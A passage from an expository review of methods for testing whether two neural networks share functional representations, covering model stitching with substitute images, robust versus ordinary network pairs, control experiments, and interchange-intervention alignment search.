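If a hybrid scores 80% with the usual marks and 50% with permuted ones, its excess agreement is 30 percentage points. A hybrid that ignores the marks should score about the same in both cases. The receiving network hardly responds to the marks, so its own predictions barely change when they are permuted and can serve as a reference.

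The experiment used three kinds of marked image. In the easiest, each class had its mark in a fixed place. In another, the mark's colour indicated the class but its position didn't. In the control, random noise replaced the informative marks. Standard stitching used informative marks under every objective, most of all when their position was fixed. When the connector learned from substitutes, excess agreement fell sharply, often to near zero, about the same as in the noise control, but label matching again didn't improve.

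The size of the improvement depended on the architecture. On the small transformer, ViT-Tiny, direct matching on substitutes removed the effect much better than functional latent alignment, and output matching still led to some use of the marks. On the convolutional networks and ViT-Base, direct matching and functional latent alignment did about equally well.

Low excess agreement isn't enough to show a good match, because a hybrid that has failed completely also has zero excess agreement. If its agreement probability is 10% with both the usual marks and permuted ones, it ignores the marks and everything else. Evaluators therefore need to report the level of agreement as well as the difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives that achieve higher agreement also tend to exploit unseen cues more.

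### Robust and non-robust pairs

When Balogh and Jelasity trained connectors on the labels of unaltered images, robust and non-robust networks appeared compatible at every cut. Label matching misses differences in invariances, so Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with the other objectives. They stitched two robust and two ordinary ResNet-18s in every combination. They trained and scored each connector on either only unaltered images or only adversarial ones, so that good performance on one kind couldn't offset poor performance on the other.

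With standard stitching, direct matching and functional latent alignment gave a smooth transition between the two networks in every combination. Output matching failed when the receiving network was non-robust and the training images were adversarial. With substitutes, robust and non-robust networks no longer looked alike, even on unaltered images, and pairs of robust networks scored higher than any other combination. Robust pairs also scored highest on the other architectures.

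This result fits the high agreement between robust networks in the table from Nanda and colleagues, but it may depend on the networks having learned robustness in the same way. Both robust networks in the stitching experiment were trained by the same method. When Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained by three different methods, all with similar plain and robust accuracy, most pairs shared their invariances only moderately, with scores around 0.5.

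Networks that share invariances can also give different answers on ordinary photographs. As the ImageNet networks studied by Klabunde and colleagues became more robust, their predictions agreed more on inverted images but less on ordinary ones, where differences in their classification layers reduced agreement.

### Could the odd images cause the low scores?

Substitutes made from noise often look nothing like photographs. This alone might make a receiving network respond erratically, and the connector would then learn from erratic targets. Feather and colleagues found that robust networks tend to produce more natural-looking substitutes, which could also explain part of the advantage of robust pairs.

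Athanasiadis and colleagues ran several controls. In one, label matching still worked on the substitutes, which shows that the front network's activations for them retain the class information. In another, they stitched a network to itself and gave the original image to one copy and its substitute to the other, then repeated the test with the images swapped. On CIFAR-10, direct matching was close to perfect in these tests, so the two images produced almost the same activations at the cut. Label matching also gave fairly high agreement.

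The substitutes matched the originals less well on the higher-resolution images, diverging noticeably in the early or middle layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their main results, because the scores mostly fell steadily with depth instead of dropping where the substitutes were poor. Standard stitching also used random flips and crops of the images, which training on substitutes left out because a cropped substitute might no longer match its original. When they trained both without flips and crops, the results changed little.

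These controls show that the substitutes work for the front network, but not how a different network would respond to any noise-like image, whatever cues it used. Stitching a network to itself can't show this either, because the images were optimised for that same network.

The comparison between front networks is better evidence. The network with a different random start and the pixel-trained network produced substitutes by the same method, and the same receiving network processed them. If odd images alone explained the low scores, both pairs should have scored about equally badly. The pixel-trained network's score fell much further, which suggests a real difference in cues, although its substitutes may also have been odder. An absolute score is harder to interpret, because a moderately low one could reflect invariances that even two ordinary networks trained in the same way don't share.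 The fair baseline is therefore a front network that differs from the receiving one only in its random start.

The method used to make the substitute images also matters. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that different loss functions for making these images can lead to very different conclusions about whether networks share people's invariances. Feather and colleagues found that adding a preference for smooth images made an ordinary network's metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than a robust network's. A stitching result would be more convincing if it held for more than one way of making the images.

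### Other limits of the substitute-image test

The test detects which information the front network has discarded by the cut, but not directly which information it goes on to use. An early layer discards little, so a substitute made there looks much like the original, and training on it is nearly the same as standard stitching. A high score at an early cut is therefore weak evidence that two networks rely on the same cues.

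A related gap appears when the front network passes on more information than the receiving network uses. Suppose the front layers preserve both shape and colour, but the receiving network uses only shape. The substitutes will then preserve both, so the receiving network will answer correctly for them. Colour still predicts those answers, and the connector could learn to use it. The hybrid would then do well on ordinary test images but fail on a red 7. In the experiments, training on substitutes reduced reliance on unseen marks, even for networks that differed only in their random start. The method doesn't guarantee this, so it is worth also testing with cue-conflict or permuted-mark images.

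Athanasiadis and colleagues also assume that training on ordinary images finds a unique best connector, so they count any different connector trained on substitutes as violating their requirement. Real training can miss the best connector for other reasons, as happened when output matching failed to stitch ViT-Base to itself. A low score for ViT-Base with output matching is therefore weak evidence about the networks.

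No objective was best in every case. Functional latent alignment generally gave higher agreement than direct matching without using unseen cues much more, except on ViT-Tiny. Output matching generally gave the highest agreement on transformers, but used unseen cues more. Picking whichever objective gives the most plausible answer could confirm an evaluator's prior belief, so it is safer to choose one using self-stitched and deliberately mismatched pairs before testing the pair of interest.

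All of these experiments use image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true functional similarity exists to check them against. They compared their method with CKA calculated on substitutes, a simpler method that needs no connector. Both revealed differences that did not show up on ordinary images, but their results sometimes differed considerably, so CKA can't replace the stitching test.

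### Changing a variable inside the network

An evaluator can also test which cue a hybrid uses by changing the activations instead of the image. If the evaluator can identify the part of the front network's activation that represents background colour, they could replace it with the corresponding part from an image with another background, pass the result through the connector, and see whether the hybrid's answer changes. The intact shape network doesn't change its answer when the background changes, so a hybrid that preserves its behaviour shouldn't either. Replacing the part that represents shape with the corresponding part from an image of another digit should change the answer to that digit.

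*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) applies this kind of test to pairs of networks. Most of its experiments use small sequence models that perform counting tasks. In one task, the model reads between 1 and 20 object symbols, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response symbols before stopping. The internal variable of interest is the count.

For each network, the method learns a rotation Q, up to a scaling factor, that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few dimensions. Let h_f be the front network's activation for one input and h_g the receiving network's activation for another. The new activation is

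ĥ = Q_g⁻¹[(I − D)Q_g h_g + D Q_f h_f]

where D keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix. The chosen dimensions come from the front network and all the others stay as they were in the receiving network. If the front network has read five objects and the receiving network has read three, the receiving network should now produce five responses.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new cases in which the network behaves as it should after such a swap. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions between the networks and also on swaps within each network. The within-network swaps push the rotations toward separating relevant information from the rest. Grant reports the score for the worst direction, so a pair can't pass by succeeding in only one direction.

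Standard stitching replaces the receiving network's entire activation, so the connector needs to produce only one activation that works for each answer. That activation doesn't have to work across the natural variation in the rest of the receiving network's activity. In the swap, the transferred part has to work alongside whatever else the receiving network currently represents. Grant's algebra also shows that a stitching connector can use directions that have no effect on the front network's own behaviour.

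In networks trained on the counting task from different random starts, Grant's method could compress the behaviour to as few as four dimensions, while stitching was nearly perfect with a connector of rank 2, whose output varies in only two directions. This is consistent with stitching being the easier test, though it doesn't prove that the connector used directions the front network ignores. If the swap covers every dimension, Grant's method becomes equivalent to stitching and loses this advantage.

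Swaps can also expose a difference that similarity scores miss. Recurrent networks carry a running count from one symbol to the next, while the transformers in these experiments recompute the count at each step. CKA similarity between the two kinds of network was fairly high, but interchange accuracy was low, as it should be, because replacing a transformer's internal state at one step doesn't change the count it computes at the next. In another comparison, recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks each had a single internal number variable, but the variable didn't transfer fully from one task's network to another's.

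Nobody seems to have run such a test on the colour and shape networks of Smith and colleagues, where the right response to each swap is known. The evaluator would first need to find the colour and shape variables, so the test, like cue-conflict images, would cover only the cues that someone has thought of. Most of Grant's tasks are also much simpler than image classification, and he acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that a swap excludes all irrelevant activity.

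The maps that locate the variables have to be simple, for the same reason that connectors do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can always match a network perfectly to a proposed set of variables. In its experiments, nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. Restricting the map to a rotation avoids this problem, but a rotation can miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly.

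Swapping parts of activations can also create combinations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which the native activations for a class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from their natural distribution in practice. These shifts could switch on the hidden pathways described earlier.

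To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards native activations with the intended values of the variables. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought altered activations closer to native ones without lowering intervention accuracy. For a stitched classifier, the natural reference would be the receiving network's own activations for images that really have the new shape or background.
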